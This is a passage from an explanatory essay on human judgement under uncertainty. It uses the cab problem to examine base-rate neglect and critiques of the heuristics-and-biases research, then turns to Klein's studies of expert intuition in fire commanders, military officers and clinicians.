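In the cab problem, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue, in a city where only 15% of cabs are Blue. Most people put the chance that the cab was Blue at about 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 41%. The table shows why, using 100 accidents, with 15 of them involving Blue cabs to match their share of the city's cabs.

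| | Witness says "Blue" | Witness says "Green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab was Blue | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cab was Green | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness is right in 80 of the 100 accidents, but reports of "Green" are right 68 times out of 71 (96%) and reports of "Blue" only 12 times out of 29 (41%). Someone who answers 80% has given the witness's overall accuracy, although the question is about a report of "Blue". Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

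It isn't obvious that a belief about a single accident can be wrong for being 80% rather than 41%. *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) points out that people who know different things may reasonably give the same event different probabilities. It describes two ways of judging a set of probabilities. The set is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so that the chances someone gives to each horse in a race add up to 100%. It is well calibrated if it matches the facts, so that 70% of the statements someone is 70% sure of are true. If the figures in the problem are accurate, the popular answer of 80% fails both tests. It is inconsistent with the other figures, and someone who gave it after every report of "Blue" would find that the cab was blue only 41% of the time.

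In one of his chapters for the 1993 book *Decision Making in Action*, Marvin Cohen made six challenges to this way of identifying errors. He began by granting that people's judgements are inconsistent and asking whether this does any harm. He then proposed several other accounts of what a mistake is, and ended by denying that the judgements are inconsistent.

### Do the errors do much harm?

Experimenters look for problems in which a heuristic and the formal rule give different answers, so their results don't show how often the two disagree in ordinary life. Suppose an insurer has to name the company responsible in each of the 100 accidents. If it always believes the witness, it will be right 80 times. If it follows Bayes' rule, it will always blame Green, because Green is more likely to be responsible even when the witness says "Blue", and it will be right 85 times. The two policies agree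 in the 71 accidents where the witness says "Green", and the cab problem is about one of the 29 where the witness says "Blue".

*Expert Intuition Is Not Rational Choice* (Gigerenzer, 2019) gives another example of selective testing. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think R is more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, when the reverse is true. They attributed this to the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But all five consonants they tested are more common in third place, whereas most consonants are more common in first. When researchers repeated the study with all the letters, people's estimates closely matched the true ranking.

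Cohen also cited Jay Christensen-Szalanski, who found that an impressive group of biases in medical diagnosis had few opportunities to occur and hardly affected treatment. More recently, Gigerenzer and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers on inconsistent judgements and found little or no evidence that the inconsistency made anyone poorer, sicker or less happy. Gigerenzer admits that this lack of evidence does not show that inconsistency is harmless. An experiment that uses a hypothetical case, such as the one about the cab, could hardly have detected any harm.

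Baruch Fischhoff, who worked in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, had already answered some of these arguments. One was a proof that moderate errors barely affect the expected result when people choose from a continuous range, such as how much to invest. Fischhoff (1985), in *Prejudices about Bias*, replied that the proof does not cover yes-or-no choices, such as whether to operate on a patient, or cases where many small errors add up. A court deciding whether the Blue company is liable faces a similar choice to the surgeon's. The harm from an error also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of cabs were Blue, always believing the witness would be right 80% of the time, but always blaming Green would be right 99% of the time. People also have little chance to learn from an error that rarely does harm, so Fischhoff thought they might be especially vulnerable on the few occasions when it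 matters.

Cohen accepted that heuristics have predictable weaknesses and considered it an error to do nothing about them. By this standard, people can generally trust witnesses but should take more care when a witness reports something rare.

### Can later evidence put things right?

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to judge once and for all. Cohen's next argument was that a poor first judgement may do little damage if more evidence is on its way. An investigator could look for other witnesses, or for paint on the victim's car. If further witnesses are equally accurate, independent of each other and all say "Blue", the base rate soon makes little difference:

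| Witnesses who say "Blue" | Chance of Blue by Bayes' rule | Chance of Blue if one ignores the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 80% |
| 2 | 74% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 98% |

But somebody has to look for the other witnesses. An investigator who mistakenly puts the chance at 80% rather than 41% has less reason to keep looking, and may stop before finding the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

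The opposite mistake may be excusable for similar reasons. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues showed people two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue, the other with 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter chose a bag at random and drew chips from it, putting each one back. If 8 of 12 chips are red, the odds that they came from the mostly red bag are (70/30)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 70% and 80%. This tendency to change one's mind too little is called conservatism. Ayton and Pascoe note that it varied a good deal with small changes in the task, and that people changed their minds too much when the chips were weak evidence.

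Cohen suggested that caution can be sensible where reports often repeat one another and people will have time to adjust. But each chip provided new evidence, because the draws were independent. His suggestion may explain why people were cautious, but it doesn't make their answers about the chips correct.

The argument also assumes that people learn from the results of their judgements. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, describe an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which subjects learned only partly from feedback. They diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and were told immediately after each diagnosis whether it was right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, when subjects estimated how often patients with a particular symptom had the rarer disease, they answered as though the two diseases were equally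 common. Cohen would readily call this an error, since he thought people go wrong when they fail to respond to feedback or to adjust as a situation develops.

### Is inconsistency the price of using knowledge?

People understand new situations by comparing them with patterns and stories they already know. Jurors, for example, assemble trial evidence into a story about what happened. Cohen argued that such thinking produces some biases as a by-product, and that people who gave it up for formal methods might do worse overall, because they could no longer use much of what they know. Formal methods also require precise figures that people often don't have.

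It is easier to fit a witness's report into a causal account of the accident than the number of cabs each company runs. Tversky and Kahneman tried another version of the problem, in which the two companies were the same size but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. Bayes' rule again gives 41%, but this time people took much more notice of the base rate, which they could easily explain by imagining that the Green company had reckless drivers.

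The mistake Cohen recognised here is failing to make good use of one's knowledge. The cab problem gives people very little to use, so it is a poor test of this argument. But without some test, a defender could attribute any strange answer to knowledge that nobody has identified.

Ecological rationality offers a way to check. Researchers in this school state a heuristic exactly, describe an environment, and work out whether the heuristic does better there than more complicated methods. The rule "believe the witness" is simple enough to show how this works. If b is the share of cabs that are Blue, a report of "Blue" is more likely right than wrong when

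b × 0.80 > (1 − b) × 0.20

which means when b is above 20%. By the same reasoning, a report of "Green" is more likely right than wrong when b is below 80%. Between these limits, a person who believes the witness will always blame the same company as someone who uses Bayes' rule, without having to find out how many cabs each company owns. The experimenters' figure of 15% lies just outside the range. Whether the rule is a good one therefore depends on how often real witnesses report things that are as rare as Blue cabs, which researchers could measure. They could also check whether people stop believing witnesses at about the right point.

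Gigerenzer thinks that naturalistic researchers would benefit from models this exact. He admires Klein's work but complains that terms such as "pattern matching" don't explain how the process works. As a more precise example, he cites a study of 49 property investors in Dallas. All used a rule of the form "invest if I can get at least this return within this many years", and 82% considered no more than three sites. These findings describe the investors' strategy clearly, but to know whether it was a good one, we would have to compare their profits with those of a more thorough method.

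### Is the calculation worth the effort?

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and mental capacity should often accept the first option that is good enough. Later researchers found that people switch between shortcuts to suit the task. For instance, counting the advantages of each option works well if the advantages are about equally important, but badly if one matters far more than the rest. Cohen concluded that a shortcut is a mistake only if it strikes a bad balance between accuracy and effort. Someone can go wrong by refusing to make a small effort that would greatly improve the answer, or by working hard for an improvement that doesn't matter.

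Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had complained in a 1981 review that claims of this kind are too easy to make. A clever defender can invent a benefit for any behaviour, and some habits outlive their usefulness. Cohen replied that such claims can be tested: if the benefit disappears, the behaviour should eventually change. But the change may take generations if the habit is inherited. Cohen pointed out that a captive squirrel will try to bury nuts in a concrete floor, although burying them is useful in the wild. If people's biases are like this, an hour-long experiment can't show that they were never useful.

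Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 article, makes a more definite claim. It predicts that people will use the heuristic with the best balance of results and costs among those their brains can carry out. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the measure, which in simplified form is

resource rationality of h = E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ)]

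Here h is a heuristic, u(result) is how much the person values the result, and the cost is what they give up by devoting mental resources ρ to the problem for time t. E stands for the expected average.

If naming the right company is worth 1, believing the witness scores 0.80 and using Bayes' rule scores 0.85, minus the effort each takes. If a right answer is worth $1,000, the calculation is worth doing only if the extra effort is worth less than $50. But always blaming Green also scores 0.85, and it requires neither a calculation nor a witness, so limited capacity can't by itself explain why people prefer the witness to the base rate when they have both figures in front of them. It might explain a general habit of trusting witnesses, if people usually don't know the base rate.

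Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested the approach on another bias, anchoring, in 2018. People who begin from a particular number when estimating a quantity usually end up too close to it. If they stop adjusting because further thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for mistakes is higher. The researchers varied the two penalties separately and found both effects. This is good evidence for Cohen's argument, because a fixed flaw in people's thinking would not respond to penalties in this way, and the change took place within the experiment.

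Others have used the same idea to grade people's strategies. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a plan by the rewards it earns minus a penalty for the thinking behind it, and applies this score to both people and computer programs. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) provides a framework for problems in which people choose how much mental effort to use as they go. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) extends the approach to mathematical problem-solving.

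However, if researchers decide how much weight to give effort only after seeing the results, they can make almost any behaviour look efficient. This worried Einhorn and Hogarth. Simon pointed out that choosing the best shortcut also takes effort, possibly more than the shortcut saves. People may therefore have learned which shortcuts work without ever comparing them.

### Have the experimenters used the wrong model?

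So far Cohen had accepted that 41% is the right answer. His fifth challenge was that a Bayesian who understood the problem as the subjects do might give a different answer. On this view a mistake is still an inconsistency, but the experimenter has to judge it against what the subject actually believes.

One such belief concerns the base rate. Bayes' rule requires the chance that a Blue cab would be in an accident like this one, at night and with a driver who flees, but the problem gives only the share of cabs in the city. The larger company may train its drivers better, which would make each Blue cab more likely than each Green one to cause such an accident. If it were twice as likely, the answer would be 59%. For 80% to be correct, it would have to be nearly six times as likely (85/15 = 5.7), so that the starting chances were equal.

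In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out that the usual solution treats the witness as someone who ignores base rates, which is the error the subjects are accused of. A cab's colour is hard to make out at night, so the witness needs a cut-off for how blue a cab must look before saying "Blue". Suppose that the court tested the witness with equal numbers of each colour, and that the witness's cut-off was halfway between the two. On the street, a witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare should require a stronger impression of blue before reporting one.

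Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, shows how much difference this makes. The figures below assume that impressions of the two colours follow bell curves of equal width.

| Witness's policy | Says "Blue" when cab is Blue | Says "Blue" when cab is Green | Chance of Blue after "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off as in the court's test | 80% | 20% | 41% |
| Make as few mistakes as possible | 43% | 3.1% | 71% |
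| Treat wrongly naming Blue as twice as bad as missing it | 27% | 1.1% | 81% |

The cautious witness seldom says "Blue" but is usually right when they do, so the popular answer becomes almost exactly correct. This defence works only if the witness was more cautious on the night of the accident than in court. If the court tested the witness with the city's usual mixture of cabs, the 80% figure already reflects any caution and the answer is still 41%. There is also no sign that subjects think about cut-offs.

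Cohen conceded that some Bayesian model can fit almost any behaviour if one may choose its structure and figures freely, so finding a model that fits doesn't prove that people reasoned well. He thought it just as arbitrary to assume that the experimenters' model is the right one, and wanted to suspend judgement until someone found out what subjects believe. In his view, people could reason well without doing the sums if they responded in roughly the right way to the things that matter, such as how trustworthy the base rate is.

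In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers, subjects had good reason to doubt that the descriptions were drawn at random, since the experimenters had written them to fit stereotypes. Gigerenzer and two colleagues therefore let subjects draw the descriptions themselves. Gigerenzer (1991) concluded that base-rate neglect disappears under these conditions. Kahneman and Tversky replied that subjects did use the base rate more, but that their answers to all six informative descriptions still departed from Bayes' rule by 6.6% to 15.5%, in the direction of the stereotype. In other studies, people who drew numbered balls from a bingo cage also gave the base rate too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the research that people generally underweight stated base rates but don't ignore them. Distrust of the experimenter seems to explain only part of the original result.

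*The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) proposes that people combine a base rate with other evidence when both seem equally relevant to the case. This would explain why they pay more attention to a company's accident record than to the size of its fleet. But it would not justify ignoring fleet size when that is the only base rate they have. Cohen admitted a related difficulty. People use the share of cabs in the city when nobody mentions a witness, and it is hard to see why they should trust this figure on its own but not when a witness disagrees with it.

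### Is Bayes' rule the right standard?

Cohen thought that assumption-based reasoning could explain the change. People who know only that 15% of cabs are Blue may assume, for want of anything better, that this is a fair guide to who causes accidents, without firmly believing it. When the witness says "Blue", the conflict leads them to re-examine the assumption and drop it. On this account, they have only withdrawn an assumption, so their beliefs haven't become inconsistent.

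On Cohen's account, people drop the base rate because it conflicts with what the witness says. But the conflict gives them equal reason to doubt the witness, who is wrong one time in five. The account can also be tested. If the witness says "Green", there is no conflict, so people should keep the base rate and answer close to 96%. If they still answer 80%, they are dropping the base rate for some other reason.

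The case for a different standard is stronger when people know very little. Suppose one tennis match is between two players you have watched for years and know to be evenly matched, and another is between two strangers. You might give each player a 50% chance. Under standard Bayesian theory, you should then be equally willing to bet on either match, but many people prefer to bet on the players they know. Cohen found this reasonable. He thought that when people know too little, they may choose by some other rule, such as avoiding the worst possible result.

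Cohen's sixth challenge lists further errors. People can explain away too much contrary evidence, or take a report at face value when they should have questioned it. They can overlook an important exception, or worry so much about far-fetched ones that they never act. It is hard to know where the limits lie. Michael Doherty, who had run the experiment about the clay pot, complained in a critical chapter for the same book that naturalistic decision making has no account of what counts as an error. He asked how anyone studying a fire commander could tell whether the commander had decided well. The complaint is unfair to Cohen, who names many errors, but Cohen gives no measure for most of them.

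Doherty also defended decision theory on the grounds that it is easy to refute. It predicts exactly what a consistent person would do, so a single inconsistent choice shows that it doesn't describe people perfectly. A theory that predicts only that experts will differ somehow from novices, however, can pass a test for many reasons. He thought formal analysis was unsuitable for a commander at a fire but might be useful for deciding where to build the fire station.

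Gigerenzer attacked the Bayesian standard on other grounds. Some statisticians define probability as how often something happens in the long run, and refuse to give a probability to a single event such as one accident. If they are right, no answer about a single cab can be wrong. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the 12 biases in their 1974 paper involve probabilities of this kind. Many of the others concern frequencies or quantities, where anyone can compare people's estimates with the facts. This reply defends most of their programme but doesn't settle the argument over the cab. Researchers can avoid the objection by asking instead how many of 29 reports of "Blue" are correct.

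### Could everyone be reasoning badly?

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further than Marvin Cohen. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), he argued that experiments could never show ordinary people to be systematically irrational.

L. J. Cohen started from the question of what justifies a rule of reasoning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had answered that we adjust rules and particular judgements to each other. We give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Philosophers call the resulting fit reflective equilibrium. Cohen argued that the particular judgements must come from ordinary people, because there is nowhere else to get them, and that a psychologist describing people's basic ability to reason has to rely on the same judgements. He concluded that this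 ability can't conflict with the correct rules, just as the speakers of a language can't all be wrong about its grammar. He accepted that people may still make slips, fall for illusions or lack mathematical training.

L. J. Cohen applied this view to a medical version of the cab problem. A patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for each disease indicates B. Each disease is fatal without its own treatment, and the patient can't have both treatments. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 19/23, or 83%, but Cohen thought the patient should choose the treatment for B. In his view, base rates matter to an administrator who wants the best results over many patients, whereas a patient wants to know about their own case.

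This is hard to accept given the numbers. Of 2,000 such patients, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test indicates B for 380 of the patients with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 choose the treatment for B, 380 of them will die, and if they all choose the treatment for A, 80 will. A patient who knows nothing else about their own case has no reason to think they are one of the 80. If the patient had some special reason to think B likely, such as a recent visit to a place where it is common, the base rate of 19 to 1 would no longer apply.

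Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a more general objection to Goodman in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Gamblers might accept the principle that tails is more likely after a run of heads, bet accordingly and see no reason on reflection to change either the principle or their bets. Their rule and their judgements would then be in equilibrium but still wrong about coins. Stich and Nisbett suggested that justification depends instead on the considered views of experts, though experts can be wrong too.

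Marvin Cohen took a position between the two. He agreed that people's actual judgements are evidence about the right standard, especially if successful experts share them. But he also wanted a standard to have attractive general principles and to suit what people know, and he thought that success in the world could show one equilibrium to be better than another. The gamblers' equilibrium does badly on this last point, since anyone can toss a coin a few thousand times and check. He added that if behaviour were the only test, no analysis could ever improve a decision, because any method that contradicted people's judgements would be wrong by definition.

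### Do abler reasoners agree with the standard?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence that could help settle such disputes. In *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), they argued that if people who understand a problem better tend to accept the standard answer, this is a reason to think the standard is right. If more able people are no more likely to give that answer, the experimenters may have chosen the wrong standard, or the subjects may have understood the problem differently.

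One test used Tversky and Kahneman's description of Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Of 150 students, 81% made this mistake. Their average score on the SAT, an American college admissions test, was 82 points lower than that of the students who avoided it. More able students also did better on Wason's card selection task. These results make it harder to argue that the popular answers are the intelligent ones.

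The cab problem was an exception. On problems like it, where the base rate has no causal connection with the event, students who gave the Bayesian answer showed no clear advantage in ability. This kind of evidence therefore gives little support to the Bayesian standard in psychologists' favourite example of base-rate neglect.

Evidence about ability also has limits. Able students may have learned the approved answer in a statistics class, and they can share a mistake with everyone else. Nor does evidence about ability change the arithmetic. Anyone who accepts the table of 100 accidents as a fair description of the problem has to accept that 12 of the 29 reports of "Blue" are right. We cannot tell from the ability results, or from a survey of answers alone, whether the students who answered 80% had accepted that description.

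## Does experience remove the biases?

Few of the students who take part in these experiments have ever investigated a road accident or planned a battle, and Gary Klein's objection to the research starts from this inexperience. He argues that people who have done a job for years do well because they recognise the situations they face. If he is right, students' errors with unfamiliar puzzles are a poor guide to how professionals think at work.

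### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) is the full account of the study that started this line of research. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it for decision points, the moments when the officer could have done something else. They looked first for signs that the officer had compared options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

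Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points studied and had to invent a response at 11. At the other 127 (81%), they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a commander who recognises the type of situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what the usual response is. He considers that response first, without looking for others. If there is time, he imagines carrying it out in this particular place. He goes ahead if he foresees no serious problem, and changes the response if he sees a problem he can fix. If he can't fix it, he rejects the response and considers the next most typical one.

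In one of the incidents, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander thought first of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for similar reasons, and could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He had considered four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

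The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander had foreseen the problems with the harness but not the problem with the belt, and he realised only afterwards that the best option would have been to tie a rope to her wrists.

### What protects a commander from a wrong first impression?

A commander who settles on one view of a fire within seconds resembles the doctor who settled on pneumonia. In Klein's model, the commander is protected because he knows what should happen next and thinks again if it doesn't. One commander found a fire in the laundry chute of an apartment building. He had seen no smoke outside, so he judged that the fire had just started and sent crews upstairs to get above it. They reported that it had already passed them. He went back to the front of the building, saw smoke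 coming from under the roof, and realized that the fire had reached the fourth floor and was spreading along the hall. He stopped trying to put it out, called for more crews and began a search for residents.

At a plastics factory, another commander aimed his hoses at what he thought was the source of the fire. If he was right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. This was a positive test, but unlike the doctor's blood test it was a good one, because white smoke would have been unlikely if the water was missing the fire. Experience can improve people's tests by teaching them which signs seldom appear when they are wrong, even if they never think about likelihood ratios.

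However, imagining what should happen has its limits. Klein (1993), in *A Recognition-Primed Decision (RPD) Model of Rapid Decision Making*, applies the model to the Israeli general who ordered a Libyan airliner forced down. The plane had seemed about to land and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do this, could not, and concluded that the flight was hostile. Klein finds it hard to name a better strategy even in hindsight. But the general wrongly took his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none.

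### What the interviews can't show

The fire officers described events from memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. When officers could not think of anything else they might have done, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might do, and sometimes suggested options themselves. Some of the 156 "decisions" were therefore choices that only the interviewers had noticed. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way, although a later study by Klein's group found 87% to 94% agreement.

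Klein's 1993 chapter compares the results with those of other studies:

| Who made the decisions | Decision points | Made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders (the original study) | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, difficult decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, difficult decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training | 55 | 42% |
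| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Klein classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had compared two options, so these figures may understate how often people relied on recognition. The original study also counted trivial decisions, which helps explain its high figure. The difference between expert and novice fire commanders is in the direction Klein expected, but with so few decisions it could easily be due to chance.

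One unusual fire better supports the idea that recognition requires experience. A blaze at an oil pumping station took a week to contain, and none of the local firefighters had dealt with anything like it. They recognised a familiar situation at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. But officers from several departments made many of these decisions together, and groups may discuss options more than individuals do.

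Klein admits he can't prove the commanders weren't comparing options unconsciously. He replies that nobody can prove something isn't happening, so the burden of proof is on those who think it is. This is reasonable, especially as the commanders insisted they had not compared anything. A more serious limit is that Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly. A commander who quickly misread a fire would count towards the 81% just like one who quickly understood it. The figures therefore don't measure how often experienced people are biased.

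### Do officers fill gaps with assumptions?

Recognition depends on having information about the situation. Cohen's thesis suggests that people will make an assumption when important information is missing. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) tried to find out how often military officers do this, using Cohen's definition of assumption-based reasoning.

Their subjects were 102 students at the staff college of the Israel Defense Forces, most of them officers between captain and lieutenant colonel. Before their course on decision making began, each student wrote an account of a decision they had made under uncertainty, judging for themselves what counted as uncertainty. The researchers found 122 instances of uncertainty in these accounts and classified each by its cause and by what the student did about it. If a student did several things, the researchers counted only the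 first. A second judge independently classified 40 of the accounts and mostly agreed.

| What the officer did | Information was missing | Situation was hard to understand | Options seemed equally good or bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for information or advice, or followed standard procedure | 7 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Made an assumption | 12 | 13 | 2 | 27 |
| Prepared for things to go wrong | 8 | 13 | 7 | 28 |
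| Weighed pros and cons | 4 | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Ignored the uncertainty, followed a hunch or gambled | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 | 122 |

Officers made assumptions in 12 of the 36 instances where information was missing (33%), and in 15 of the other 86 (17%). Assumptions were the most common response to missing information, as Cohen might have expected, but officers responded in some other way two-thirds of the time. The sample is also small, so even if these instances were typical of such officers, the true rate for missing information could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

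Lipshitz and Strauss acknowledge that such accounts do not accurately record events or what people were thinking, and treat them as evidence of the ideas officers use to make sense of their experience. An officer writing for an instructor may describe a lucky guess as a considered assumption, and few would choose to write about ignoring a danger. We also can't infer from the accounts how often officers decide in this way, because each officer chose which decision to write about.

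The researchers conclude that officers cope well with uncertainty because they respond differently to different kinds. But they did not measure whether the officers' assumptions were true or their decisions successful. Cohen excused an assumption only if the person would give it up when the evidence went against it. If an officer's assumption was never challenged, we can't tell whether he would have given it up.

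Fighter pilots are a clearer example of the reasoning Cohen had in mind. He and two colleagues reported in 1987 that if a pilot's sensors confirm a threat but can't identify it, the pilot assumes the worst, because a threat that is hard to identify is probably new and therefore more dangerous. If the sensors can't confirm a threat, pilots tend to assume there isn't one until they know more, because avoiding it would expose them to threats they already know about. They might still speed up a little in case they are wrong. These pilots could state their assumptions and the reasons for them, whereas Klein's fire commanders often said only that they knew what to do.

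### What does Klein say is wrong with research on biases?

Klein has made several criticisms of the heuristics-and-biases programme, and some are much easier to defend than others. He thought that, with hindsight, one can attribute any mistake to some bias. In 1989 he published an article called "Do decision biases explain too much", and his article for army officers from the same year gives an example. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, some psychologists suggested that the crew had expected an attack by an F-14 fighter and had therefore focused on signs of one. Klein pointed out that if the crew had missed a real F-14, people would have accused them of ignoring base rates and their own reasonable expectations.

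This is a good argument against naming a bias after an accident and treating the name as an explanation. It works less well against experiments, where researchers can predict the mistake in advance. Bayes' rule also specifies how much influence an expectation should have. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 50% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and then sees something four times as likely from an airliner as from a fighter. Their estimate should fall to 20%. If they still say 50%, they are relying too much on their expectation, and if they say 5%, too little. The rule is hard to apply to a case like the Vincennes because nobody knows the right figures.

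The same objection applies to explanations based on expertise, which can explain any result if people credit every success to experience and blame every failure on a lack of it.

Klein also argued in the 1989 article that laboratory tasks are misleading, because the evidence for biases came from artificial conditions and the biases seemed to matter very little elsewhere. Jens Rasmussen gives an example in another chapter of the 1993 book in which Klein described his model. Researchers in the 1960s had called US Navy electronics technicians unsystematic because they often made measurements whose results they could have worked out from what they already knew. When Rasmussen studied expert repairers, he found that they avoided unnecessary measurements if measuring could cause problems, such as shutting down a working system. Otherwise they cared about finishing quickly. A test that adds little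 information can still be worth doing if it is quick and harmless, since working out which tests to skip also takes time.

Sometimes the researchers have made the statistical mistake. Basketball players and coaches believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Psychologists long considered this a fallacy because they could not find the effect in shooting records. As Gigerenzer recounts, two researchers showed in 2018 that the psychologists had reasoned wrongly. Three tosses of a fair coin can produce six sequences in which at least one toss follows a head. If you work out, for each sequence, the share of those following tosses that are also heads, the average is only 42%, not 50%. A player who scores just as often after a hit as after a miss in a short record may therefore have a hot hand. Coaches were right that the effect exists, though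 this does not show that they judge its size correctly.

### Are biases just heuristics at work?

Klein's book *Streetlights and Shadows* (2009) takes ten common beliefs about decision making and offers a replacement for each. One is the belief that biases distort our thinking. According to Farnam Street's summary of the book, also titled *Streetlights and Shadows*, Klein's replacement is that biases "reflect our thinking", and that people should build up expertise so that they can use heuristics more effectively. *Real Life Comes in Shades of Gray* (2010), a review of the book, describes Klein as holding that heuristics reflect the limits of our minds but usually lead to better decisions.

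Tversky and Kahneman would have agreed with much of this, since they also thought heuristics were generally useful. Klein differs from them mainly in how he would deal with the errors. He would give people more experience to draw on, whereas Tversky and Kahneman would more often recommend a calculation.

He took a similar view of confirmation bias in his data/frame theory of sensemaking, which he developed with several colleagues in the 2000s. A frame is a story, map or plan that people use to organise what they observe, and it also affects what they look for. When an observation doesn't fit, they may question the frame, replace it with another, or keep it and explain the observation away. The doctor who decided that it was too early for pneumonia to show on the X-ray was keeping her frame. Under this theory, her behaviour looks like an ordinary part of understanding a situation. But the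 theory describes keeping a frame in the same way whether the doctor is right or wrong to keep it, so it can't be used to determine whether she made a mistake.

### Do experienced people have biases at work?

Klein's boldest claim is that heuristics and biases "do not occur in experienced decision makers working in natural settings". Gigerenzer quotes it from the anniversary edition of *Sources of Power*, Klein's 1998 book about how people use experience to make decisions in the field. None of Klein's other criticisms implies this claim. Even if laboratory tasks exaggerated biases and heuristics were useful on the whole, experienced people could still make predictable mistakes.

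Klein's own argument about the burden of proof implies that nobody can prove that experience removes the biases, but that a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim. The statisticians in Tversky and Kahneman's first study misjudged sample sizes, although choosing them is a routine part of their profession. The intelligence analysts Tolcott studied grew more confident after seeing mixed evidence. Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but paid too much attention to whether a young man looked like a good player.

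They also discuss anchoring. Suppose that some people have to say whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, one can expect their estimates to differ by as much as $35,000. People given the high figure think of Mercedes and BMWs, while those given the low one think of Volkswagens. People confidently deny that the figure influenced them. Researchers have found similarly large effects in courtrooms and property deals, so the laboratory setting can't fully explain them.

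The claim is therefore not true in general. The remaining question is which experienced people it might be true of, and for which tasks.

### Clinicians against models of themselves

Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg compared experienced judges with simple formulas. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Each of the 861 patients had a separate diagnosis to check the judgements against. Goldberg estimated statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, and used those weights to build a formula imitating that clinician. When the clinicians and their formulas judged new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

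This seems odd, because a formula knew nothing about patients except what Goldberg had inferred from the clinician's own judgements. But a formula always gives the same answer to the same scores, and people don't. If a clinician's departures from the formula are random, then

accuracy of the clinician = accuracy of the formula × consistency

Here accuracy is the correlation between the judgements and the truth, and consistency is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the formula's. In an invented example, if the formula's accuracy is 0.40 and the clinician's consistency is 0.80, the clinician's accuracy is 0.32. Clinicians could have beaten their formulas by departing from them for good reasons, such as noticing an informative combination of scores. Since they almost never beat them, their departures must generally have reduced their accuracy on balance.

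Goldberg's study shows that experience does not guarantee good judgement. It is weaker evidence about biases, because biases are systematic errors rather than random inconsistency. The clinicians also had only test scores and could not meet the patients, so a naturalistic researcher would say the study excluded most of what they were good at.

Across a wider range of studies, formulas still beat human judges more often than they lose to them. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judges with formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical method did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the weak cues available in most of these tasks, not to human incompetence. Formulas are better at finding weak cues and using them the same way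 each time. Kahneman and Klein found no cases where clinicians had overlooked an obvious, reliable sign that the formula used.

### When can we trust an expert's intuition?

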